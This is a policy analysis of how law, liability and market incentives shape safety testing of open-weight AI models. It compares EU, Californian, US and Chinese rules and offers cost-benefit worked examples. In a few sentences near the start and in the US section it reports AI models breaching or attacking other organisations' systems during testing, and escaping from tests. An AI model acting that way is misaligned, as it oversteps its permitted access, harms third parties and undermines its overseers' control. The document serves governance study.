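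The best-known cases concern hosted models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations might open that month or in January. At that point the Commission had only requested information from the two companies and was assessing their replies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubt about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from tests, because it exempts research before a model reaches the market.

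That exemption is less of an obstacle to a case about open weights, because publishing the weights puts the model on the market. The Commission's staffing may be a bigger obstacle. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it has to deal with developers around the world.

The Commission's strongest sanction is recalling a model, which its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September it could do in extreme cases. It could order a developer to stop distributing the weights in the EU, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. A fine, or a demand for test results before the next release, would probably achieve more.

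### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (2025), comes closer than the EU's to requiring published tests. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU threshold. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which plainly includes publishing weights, and it has no exemption for open-weight models.

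A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model escaping control, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

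These duties would have improved several of the releases in the record, had the law been in force and the models been above its threshold. Meta, for example, could not have claimed that it had tested Llama 4 for chemical and biological risks without summarising the results. The definition also lets developers disregard information that people can already find, but only if they can find it somewhere other than in another AI model. A company therefore could not use the common argument that its model's weapons advice adds no risk because an older open-weight model gives the same advice.

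Still, SB 53 leaves much of the testing to the developer's judgement. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, including its risk thresholds and how it will use outside testers. It must follow that framework, but the state approves neither the framework nor the release. A developer can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, though it must describe and justify what it removed. Because it can publish its report at the same time as the weights, outsiders may have no chance to object before an irreversible release.

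Only California's attorney general can sue over violations, and the penalty, which applies only to companies above the revenue threshold, is at most $1 million per violation. That is small for a company able to train a frontier model, although a public lawsuit might hurt more than the fine. According to Huxiu, Illinois's law goes further by making model development a trigger for regulation and requiring annual third-party audits, though its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

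### The US federal review and the White House accord

The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review of advanced models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the review, but that it apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. After some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, the campaign defended the value of open models in general.

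MacCarthy thinks a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he argues that the campaign went too far by winning an exemption from review. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that altered another company's systems during security testing. In August 2026, Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exemption works as he describes, Muse Spark 1.2 could avoid review because Meta had chosen to publish its weights.

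Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models. A better reply is that weak safeguards are no reason to skip dangerous-capability tests.

MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban models that fail. Copies would still circulate abroad, but he argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. This would hinder users of the largest models more than users of small ones, because the largest need expensive hardware that most people rent. It would do little to stop a foreign group with its own machines, and MacCarthy accepts that stopping one requires international cooperation, particularly with China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also expects open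 weights to need separate rules. He thinks the US and China would find it easier to agree if both had leading open-weight models to regulate.

The exclusion has not stopped CAISI from testing open-weight models, but developers can ignore its findings and need not wait for them.

In September 2026, companies including Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments on AI. Meta and Nvidia both publish open weights and had stayed out of the EU code. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of the six is a Chinese developer. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures even if nobody has measured what a particular model can do.

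### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

Zhipu, now Z.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, long before it released GLM-5.2. It was one of 16 companies that agreed to them at the summit, and four more joined later. The companies promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

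By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. At least eight of the 20 signatories, including Zhipu, had therefore missed the deadline by ten months. Zhipu then released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing any hacking test results, and reportedly still without a safety framework for the model.

Z.ai could argue that its work with Concordia AI on the 2026 framework for managing the risks of open-weight models partly fulfils its promise, though late. But the framework offers general guidance to developers. It does not specify which limits Z.ai set for GLM-5.2 or whether the model stayed within them.

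The other defence is that GLM-5.2 was not a frontier model under the Seoul commitments, which define frontier AI as matching or exceeding the most advanced models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a four-month-old hosted model. On that reading, a company could lead the world in open weights and never be required to test by its promise. The definition does not excuse Zhipu's missing company framework, though, because Zhipu had promised one regardless of what it released next.

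The commitments have no regulator and no penalty, so a company that breaks them risks only its reputation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed them.

### China's commitments and binding rules

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed similar safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They agreed to red-team their models and to be more open about what the models could do. The following month, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper that contained no safety evaluation. It may have red-teamed the model privately, but it did not keep its promise to be more open.

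In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a more detailed standard, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It recommends two kinds of limit for each danger. If a model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, the framework recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, it recommends that the developer suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then tested recent leading models and found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

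The framework resembles the safety policies of Western companies and shows that Chinese institutions had a method for dangerous-capability testing by mid-2025, but it is voluntary. For a downloadable model, following a recommendation of controlled deployment would also mean withholding the weights, at least temporarily. DeepSeek made a similar idea part of its company rules in its December 2026 policy.

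China's binding rules cover different things. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with regulators. The accompanying 2024 technical requirements list 31 risks, including content that offends "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of others' rights. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

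China's generative AI rules set a legal pass mark for a test of whether chatbots refuse certain questions. This gives DeepSeek a reason to make its chatbot decline politically sensitive questions, but not to measure whether V4 Pro could break into a network. The rules also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they probably don't cover uploading weights to a foreign site.

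Other Chinese restrictions may affect weights more directly. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), another legal commentary, warns that Chinese developers that commit to EU rules could face domestic limits on sending frontier weights abroad. Such limits could delay an open release, but they concern control of technology and would not lead to a safety test.

### Why strong models escape the computing thresholds

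Both the EU and California use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A common approximation for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

About two of the six operations are used to make a prediction, and the other four to work out how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the total. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to build R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. The estimates below apply the formula to figures the developers published.

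| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Qwen3, largest version | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
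| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

For Llama 3.1, the formula gives the same figure that Meta reported. The estimates leave out later training, which both laws count. But to reach the EU threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much computing power on R1's later training as on the base model. Reaching California's threshold would have taken about 30 times the computing power of the base model.

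Llama 3.1 is the only model in the table that exceeds the EU threshold, and the only one whose developer clearly published dangerous-capability results. The law did not cause this, because its duties did not yet apply. An automatic trigger at 10^25 would have missed all three Chinese models, even though R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on reasoning. The larger models of 2026, such as V4 Pro and Kimi K3, may well exceed the EU threshold.

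A developer can tell before training ends whether its model will exceed a computing threshold, and companies have less room to dispute a count of operations than the meaning of a hacking score. But these thresholds become less reliable as developers learn to get more ability from the same computing power. GLM-5.3 also showed how much ability further training can add to an existing base model.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms improve and for adding benchmarks of capability. Lowering the threshold would cover models trained more efficiently, while raising it to keep pace with larger training runs would exempt more open-weight models. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and might need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend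 any changes to the bill's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The Commission's power to designate individual models could close the gap in the EU without a new threshold. But to use it well, the Commission must know that a model is dangerous, and CAISI's hacking results for GLM-5.2 came out a month after the weights. A rule based on capability has the same problem, because nobody can tell whether it covers a model until someone tests the model. Regulators could avoid this by requiring a short screening test of any model that its developer expects to match the best downloadable model, and full testing only for those that do well on the dangerous tasks.

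## Does releasing weights weaken or strengthen the incentive to test and protect?

Releasing weights gives a developer less reason to pay for safeguards, because downloaders can remove them. It can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to test. A developer that cannot withdraw its model has more to gain from finding dangers before release, but it usually bears a smaller share of any resulting harm. Companies that mainly publish weights have disclosed less testing than the leading hosted developers, although some hosted developers have also disclosed little. Models' growing hacking ability best explains why Z.ai and Moonshot became more careful in 2026, while DeepSeek's broader policy also looks like preparation for regulation.

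### Why a developer might test less

Harm from a misused model mostly falls on people who have no dealings with its developer. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer. They could sue the developer, but they would have to show which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this is harder with a downloaded model than with a hosted one, because a host can log what its users do. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by choosing the more dangerous kind of release, which Ramakrishnan calls a "perverse rational incentive". *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) also warns that liability for harm done with open-weight models is difficult to assign.

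Testing can itself create legal risk. If a developer finds a danger and releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyers can use the test results to argue that the company knew the risk, and a court may award punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer that never tested has no such record, which creates a temptation not to test. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have faced the same temptation. In many other dangerous industries, regulators counter it by requiring tests.

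The rewards of an open release also favour performance over safety. A company that sells access to a hosted model loses customers if the model causes trouble. An open developer can't charge for access to downloaded copies, so *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) represents its payoff as ε × α, where α is the model's performance and ε, a number between 0 and 1, is the reputation it gains per unit of performance. This formula includes no reward for safety, which is a simplification because a safety scandal can also damage a developer's reputation.

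*Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, lists other motives for publishing weights, such as pushing down the price of a rival's paid product or raising demand for the developer's other products. These rewards depend on how many people adopt the model, so delaying its release reduces them. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3's. CAISI took 22 days to evaluate GLM-5.2, so a developer that waited that long could lose much of its model's time as the newest leading release. Testing during training can avoid some of the delay.

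A competitor may also publish a similar model even if one developer is cautious. CFG contrasts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company flagged as a potential chemical and biological weapons risk, with DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. R1 scored higher on a combined benchmark, and DeepSeek published it with few constraints. The benchmark did not measure weapons knowledge, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

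CAISI and UK AISI test open-weight models at public expense, so a developer may see little point in paying for the same tests. But outside tests usually come too late to prevent a release, so they help the developer only with its next model.

### Why a developer might test more

The strongest reason to test an open-weight model before release is that the developer cannot take the weights back once they are published; CFG says there is "no undo button". Thinking Machines gave this reason for testing Inkling, and OpenAI cited safety concerns when it delayed its open-weight model in 2025.

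Anyone with the weights can check the developer's claims. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that open models allow the largest number of people to find and reduce potential harms. A developer that expects this scrutiny has a reason to test properly before claiming its model is safe. But this incentive applies only to developers that make safety claims, so scrutiny may encourage a cautious company to make none.

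A scandal could also lead governments to restrict open weights. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. Companies that depend on openness, such as DeepSeek, would have a lot to lose. But restrictions would affect every open developer, including the careful ones, so a company that provoked them would bear only part of the harm. Each company may therefore hope that the others will be careful enough to prevent restrictions.

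Reputation may matter more than legal damages. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the reputational harm from lawsuits deterred companies more than the money they stood to lose. This argument is strongest for companies such as OpenAI, which sell hosted products to customers who might leave.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to run a dangerous-capability test before release. The value of the test to the developer is:

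private value = p × H × u × s

- **p** is the chance that the test leads the developer to avert a danger.
- **H** is the harm the danger would cause.
- **u** is the share of that harm that nobody could stop after release.
- **s** is the share of the harm that the developer bears, through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation.

The value to society is p × H × u, because society bears the whole harm. A hosted model has a lower u because the host can block accounts or withdraw the model, and a government can order the host to do so. For example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's hosted Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A hosted model also has a higher s, because it has paying customers and records of use. The numbers below are invented.

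| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test averts a danger (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Harm (H) | 100 | 100 |
| Share that nobody could stop after release (u) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Share the developer bears (s) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value to society (p × H × u) | 1 | 5 |
| Value to the developer (p × H × u × s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the test | 2 | 2 |
| Does the developer run it? | No | No |
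| Is it worth running for society? | No | Yes |

The two developers have the same incentive to test, and neither does. Skipping the test is the right decision for the hosted model, because the test would cost 2 and save society only 1. For the open-weight model, the test would also cost 2 but would save society 5. An open developer can therefore have the same incentive to test as a hosted one and still fall much further short of what society needs.

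Openness weakens the incentive when the private value is lower for the open model:

p × H × u(open) × s(open) < p × H × u(hosted) × s(hosted)

If p and H are the same for both, they cancel, and the condition becomes:

s(hosted) ÷ s(open) > u(open) ÷ u(hosted)

Openness weakens the incentive to test only when the developer's share of the harm falls by a larger factor than the unstoppable share rises. In the example, the developer's share falls to a fifth and the unstoppable share rises fivefold, so the effects cancel. If the open developer bore 5% of the harm, the test's private value would drop to 0.25, weakening the incentive. If it bore 20%, the value would rise to 1, strengthening the incentive. The developer wouldn't test in either case, because it would have to bear at least 40% of the harm for a test costing 2 to be worth the money.

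The chance p depends partly on the developer's intentions. If a company will publish the weights whatever the test finds, and change nothing in response, p is zero and the test is worth nothing. The chance also rises with the model's abilities, because a test of a weak model seldom finds anything. If p rose from 5% to 20%, the private value would reach 2 for both developers, and each could just justify the test. Developers may therefore start testing as their models improve, even if the law and their share of the harm stay the same.

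The calculation for safeguards is less favourable to openness. A safeguard is worth p × H × r × s to the developer, where p is now the chance of a dangerous misuse and r is the share of harm the safeguard prevents. Suppose it would prevent half the harm from a hosted model but only 5% from an open one, because most serious attackers would remove it. With the other numbers unchanged, it is worth 1.25 to the host and 0.025 to the open developer. Society gains 2.5 from the host's safeguard and 0.25 from the open model's. Unless safeguards become much harder to remove, an open developer should put most of its effort into finding out what the model can do and deciding whether to release it.

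### Liability and the developer's share

The law affects how much of the harm a developer bears. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) criticises the tacit assumption that open-source developers are immune from liability because they give their work away. He compares this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that public benefits do not excuse carelessness. In Lawfare, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that frontier developers already face considerable risk of liability under negligence law, including for careless release.

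In practice, however, it is unclear what careful release of open weights involves. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), people usually hold closed models to the safety expectations of a product, but responsibility for an open model is not clearly divided between its developer and its users. This matters because courts look at what a reasonable developer would have done. An essay in Noema argues that a company that runs all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable if someone then jailbreaks its model for a scam. That gives companies a reason to test where testing is standard. Where most competitors publish weights without tests, a developer can more easily claim that skipping them was normal, though Ramakrishnan notes that courts may still find a common practice unreasonable.

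Very large harms create another problem, because a company can't pay more than it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets risks causing $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows what each step up is worth under strict liability, which makes the company pay for any harm it causes, careless or not. The company pays until it runs out of money.

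| Safety regime | Extra cost | Chance of disaster falls | Expected harm avoided | Expected loss the company avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | from 2% to 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $40 million more | from 1% to 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $150 million more | from 0.5% to 0.1% | $800 million | $20 million |

The company would pay for only the basic regime, even though each further step would prevent far more harm than it costs, because the company bears at most 2.5% of the damage. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, under which a careful developer might escape liability altogether and so has a reason to pay for the better regimes. In a disaster large enough to bankrupt either a hosted or an open developer, the developer's share of the damage is tiny in both cases. Openness may slightly strengthen the incentive to test and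 protect, because more of the harm is unstoppable.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives liability a larger role than Ramakrishnan does and argues that it directly addresses the risks developers impose on others. By Ramakrishnan's account, Weil has also argued for strict liability, because a developer cannot be found negligent when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to release a dangerous model as negligent in itself.

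Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing for open weights. Under either rule, a developer benefits when victims can't trace the harm to its model. Under negligence, it must also consider that a jury may blame it for choosing the riskier kind of release without a good reason, a risk that strict liability doesn't add. But neither rule is likely to have much effect on a Chinese developer whose victims are in America or Europe, since they would have to win a case and then collect the money abroad. How much of the harm a developer pays for may depend more on its country than on its choice to publish weights.

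### What public money and rules could change

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses suffer when the model gives bad advice, so they will pay more for a safer one. The supplier can still invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and captures only part of the benefit.

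Tsoy does not consider open-weight models or catastrophic risks, but the equations suggest what might happen without fees. In them, the supplier invests more in safety as its bargaining power rises. A developer that gives its model away would have no bargaining power, so its extra investment would fall to zero. Businesses that use the model would still pay for some safety training, so total investment may not fall to zero. But a business such as a travel agency pays to protect its own customers and has no reason to make the model less useful to a hacker.

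A subsidy could close the gap between the test's cost and its value to the open developer. In the worked example, a grant of 1.5 would be enough, and would buy a test worth 5 to society. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes grants, tax credits and legal protection for developers that follow good practice in testing, disclosure and release. Legal protection should depend on whether the developer acted reasonably on the test results. If running a test shields developers from lawsuits whatever it finds, they have a reason to test but less reason to hold back a dangerous model.

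Economists disagree about whether weak safety rules reduce investment in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer and the specialists who adapt its model, all subject to minimum safety requirements. Tsoy reports that a weak minimum can reduce investment in safety in that model. Tsoy adds competition among the businesses and detailed bargaining over fees, and finds no such effect, though very strict rules could drive the general developer out of the market. Neither result transfers directly to open weights, where the developer may have no fees to lose.

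*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* opposes any rules on open developers, arguing that good practice should stay voluntary because legal uncertainty could suppress a fragile community of developers. That concern is serious for a university group publishing a small model, but much less persuasive for a company such as Alibaba, which can afford a test and whose models reach millions of people.

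### Do open developers test less?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for its Summer 2026 index, using public material and a company survey. The risk assessment grade is most relevant here because it covers dangerous-capability tests, human uplift trials and outside testing.

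| Company | Home | Usual form of release | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Hosted | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Mostly hosted | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | Mostly hosted | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | Open weights until recently, now both | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | Mostly open weights | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Mostly open weights | D- | F |
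| xAI | US | Mostly hosted | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | Open weights | F | F |
| Mistral | France | Many open weights | F | F |

The overall grades only weakly support the idea that openness causes neglect. The three failing companies come from three continents, and one of them, xAI, mostly hosts its models. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. Hosting a model evidently does not guarantee a strong incentive to be careful.

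The pattern is clearer in the risk assessment grades, where all four companies that publish most or many of their weights failed and no other company did. But nine companies are too few to separate the effect of openness from other differences between them. The grades also reward disclosure, so a company that tests in private can fail. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not return the survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before GLM-5.3's delay and DeepSeek's new policy. It also did not grade Thinking Machines, an open developer that had outsiders test its model.

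Hosted models can also come out without full published test results. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a safety report only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) judged that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biology research and running cyberattacks. They noticed the problem when an earlier Pro model scored unusually well on a biology test and they found no published safety results to compare with theirs.

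In a later correction, the authors noted that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs it several times and picks the best answer. OpenAI appears to hold that such software is safe if the underlying model is. This makes the omission much less serious than releasing an untested model. Even so, running a model many times can improve its results, which is why OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology. The authors thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters. A host that can rely on filters has less need for a complete test before release, as the lower u in the worked example implies.

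Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences in country, size and culture. OpenAI ran a more demanding test on the open-weight gpt-oss than it is known to have run on GPT-5.4 Pro, which it sells. Meta, by contrast, gave no scores for the open-weight Llama 4 in 2025, but in May 2026 it published a safety and preparedness report, cited by Ramakrishnan, of at least 125 pages for Muse Spark, a hosted model. The Meta comparison is weaker evidence about openness because California's disclosure law came into force between Llama 4's release and that report. The OpenAI comparison is also complicated, because GPT-5.4 Pro probably shares its weights with a model that OpenAI did test.

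### Country, size, law and funding

Country fits the risk assessment grades almost as well as openness does, since three of the four companies that failed are Chinese. In Chang and Hsiao's article for DIGITIMES, unnamed experts say that Chinese firms are discreet about AI risks partly to avoid eroding market confidence. If so, some of the poor grades reflect secrecy and are weak evidence about testing. But country does not explain Mistral's failure or xAI's, and Tencent's testing of Hy4 shows that Chinese developers can test before release. The index includes no Chinese company that keeps all its model weights private, so it cannot show whether openness or conditions in China matter more.

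Large companies can afford more testing, but Alibaba failed on risk assessment and Meta did only slightly better. Thinking Machines, a young start-up, arranged four outside evaluations. The cost of testing is probably a real obstacle for a university laboratory, but a poor excuse for a company that can train a leading model.

Mistral comes from the region with the strictest AI law and signed the EU's code of practice, yet it received the institute's lowest overall score. The EU could not enforce its rules until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the grades are not a fair test of whether enforcement works. The institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. If those companies mostly do what their regulators require, they will test for dangerous capabilities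 when a regulator demands it.

Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, told DIGITIMES that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk reports partly to support fundraising. Investors in a company that sells to banks and hospitals want to know that its products are safe. This could explain some of the gap with Chinese developers, though xAI also needs outside money and scored badly.

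A developer's country and funding seem to explain its testing record better than its size does. Releasing weights probably matters too, but mainly in combination with those factors. A developer that releases weights, sells little to cautious customers and faces no regulator asking for test results has very little reason to pay for a test. Thinking Machines and OpenAI released weights under conditions different from these, and both tested.

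### Why four companies changed course

OpenAI, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek each gave reasons for becoming more careful about open weights. Companies tend to describe their motives favourably, so what they did, and when, is a useful check on those reasons.

| Company | What changed | Reason the company gave | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tested a worst-case version of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025 | Safety, and the need to know what attackers could do with the weights | An existing policy, applied to a release it could not undo |
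| Z.ai | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 | Hacking ability grew faster than expected | Rising capability, with some public pressure |
| Moonshot | Removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 | Hacking ability kept rising with training | Rising capability |
| DeepSeek | Published rules for releasing weights in December 2026 | Rising capability and research on severe risks | Rising capability and expected regulation |

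OpenAI's case has the least to do with a sudden rise in dangerous ability. Before gpt-oss, it had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, according to CFG, and gpt-oss turned out to be mediocre at hacking. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework for its hosted models and announced that it would apply the framework to the open one. It also had a large hosted business that a scandal over a free model could damage, so in terms of the worked example, it probably bore a larger share of any harm than a company that earned little from hosting.

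Z.ai's change is the best documented because it released two models about ten weeks apart, and only the second, GLM-5.3, came with hacking scores and a delay. Between the two releases, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai a D-, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. Any of these could have influenced the company.

But Z.ai published scores only for hacking, where its model had improved sharply. A company that mainly feared regulators would have had reason to cover biological and chemical weapons too, since the EU's rules also concern those. Rising capability is therefore the best explanation for the delay. Marketing may have played a part, because high hacking scores impress security companies that might buy Z.ai's services. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release, which is hard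 to reconcile with setting the release date before it had finished testing.

A stock listing is a less likely cause. Z.ai's shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, and investors can sell them after a scandal, so the listing should make the company bear more of any harm. The listing may have made Z.ai more sensitive to bad news, but it was not enough to make the company test, since Z.ai was already listed when it released GLM-5.2 without hacking results. None of the four companies named a listing as a reason for its changes.

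Moonshot's explanation also fits what it did, since it reported filtering out hacking data but nothing similar for biology. Public concern about AI-enabled hacking was growing at the time, and the decision earned Moonshot favourable headlines. There is no good evidence on whether Moonshot's concern about publicity or about the model itself came first.

DeepSeek also gave rising capability as the reason for its policy. 每经网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cited large jumps in model capability and research suggesting that the most advanced models may already be able to cause severe harm. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy came about a week after Concordia AI published its evaluation of V4 Pro, which is too soon for the evaluation to have prompted a 12-page policy. DeepSeek had commissioned the evaluation, so both probably came from the same longer effort.

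Regulation seems to explain DeepSeek's actions better than it explains Z.ai's or Moonshot's. DeepSeek's policy covers four kinds of risk, including manipulation, where the company had reported no sudden improvement. The policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four areas closely match those in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. It also refers to red lines in the risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review require ethics committees to have at least seven members, the same minimum DeepSeek set for its own committee. DeepSeek did not say that it was preparing for regulators, so this is an inference from the policy's content.

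Money may also have mattered. In November 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai ran an online headline asking whether a DeepSeek funding round of about 100 billion yuan had closed and saying that 31 investors had emerged. If the report is right, DeepSeek gained many outside investors shortly before it published its first detailed risk policy, as Sun's explanation would predict. But the timing could easily be a coincidence. American companies were also tightening their practices that month, and 刘 groups DeepSeek's policy with OpenAI's pause in some internal training and Anthropic's decision to delay its next model.

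DeepSeek's next open release should make its motives easier to judge. If the company was responding mainly to hacking ability, it will probably test that area most thoroughly and report little on the others. If it was preparing for regulators or reassuring investors, it has reason to publish results in all four areas, including those where the model is weak.
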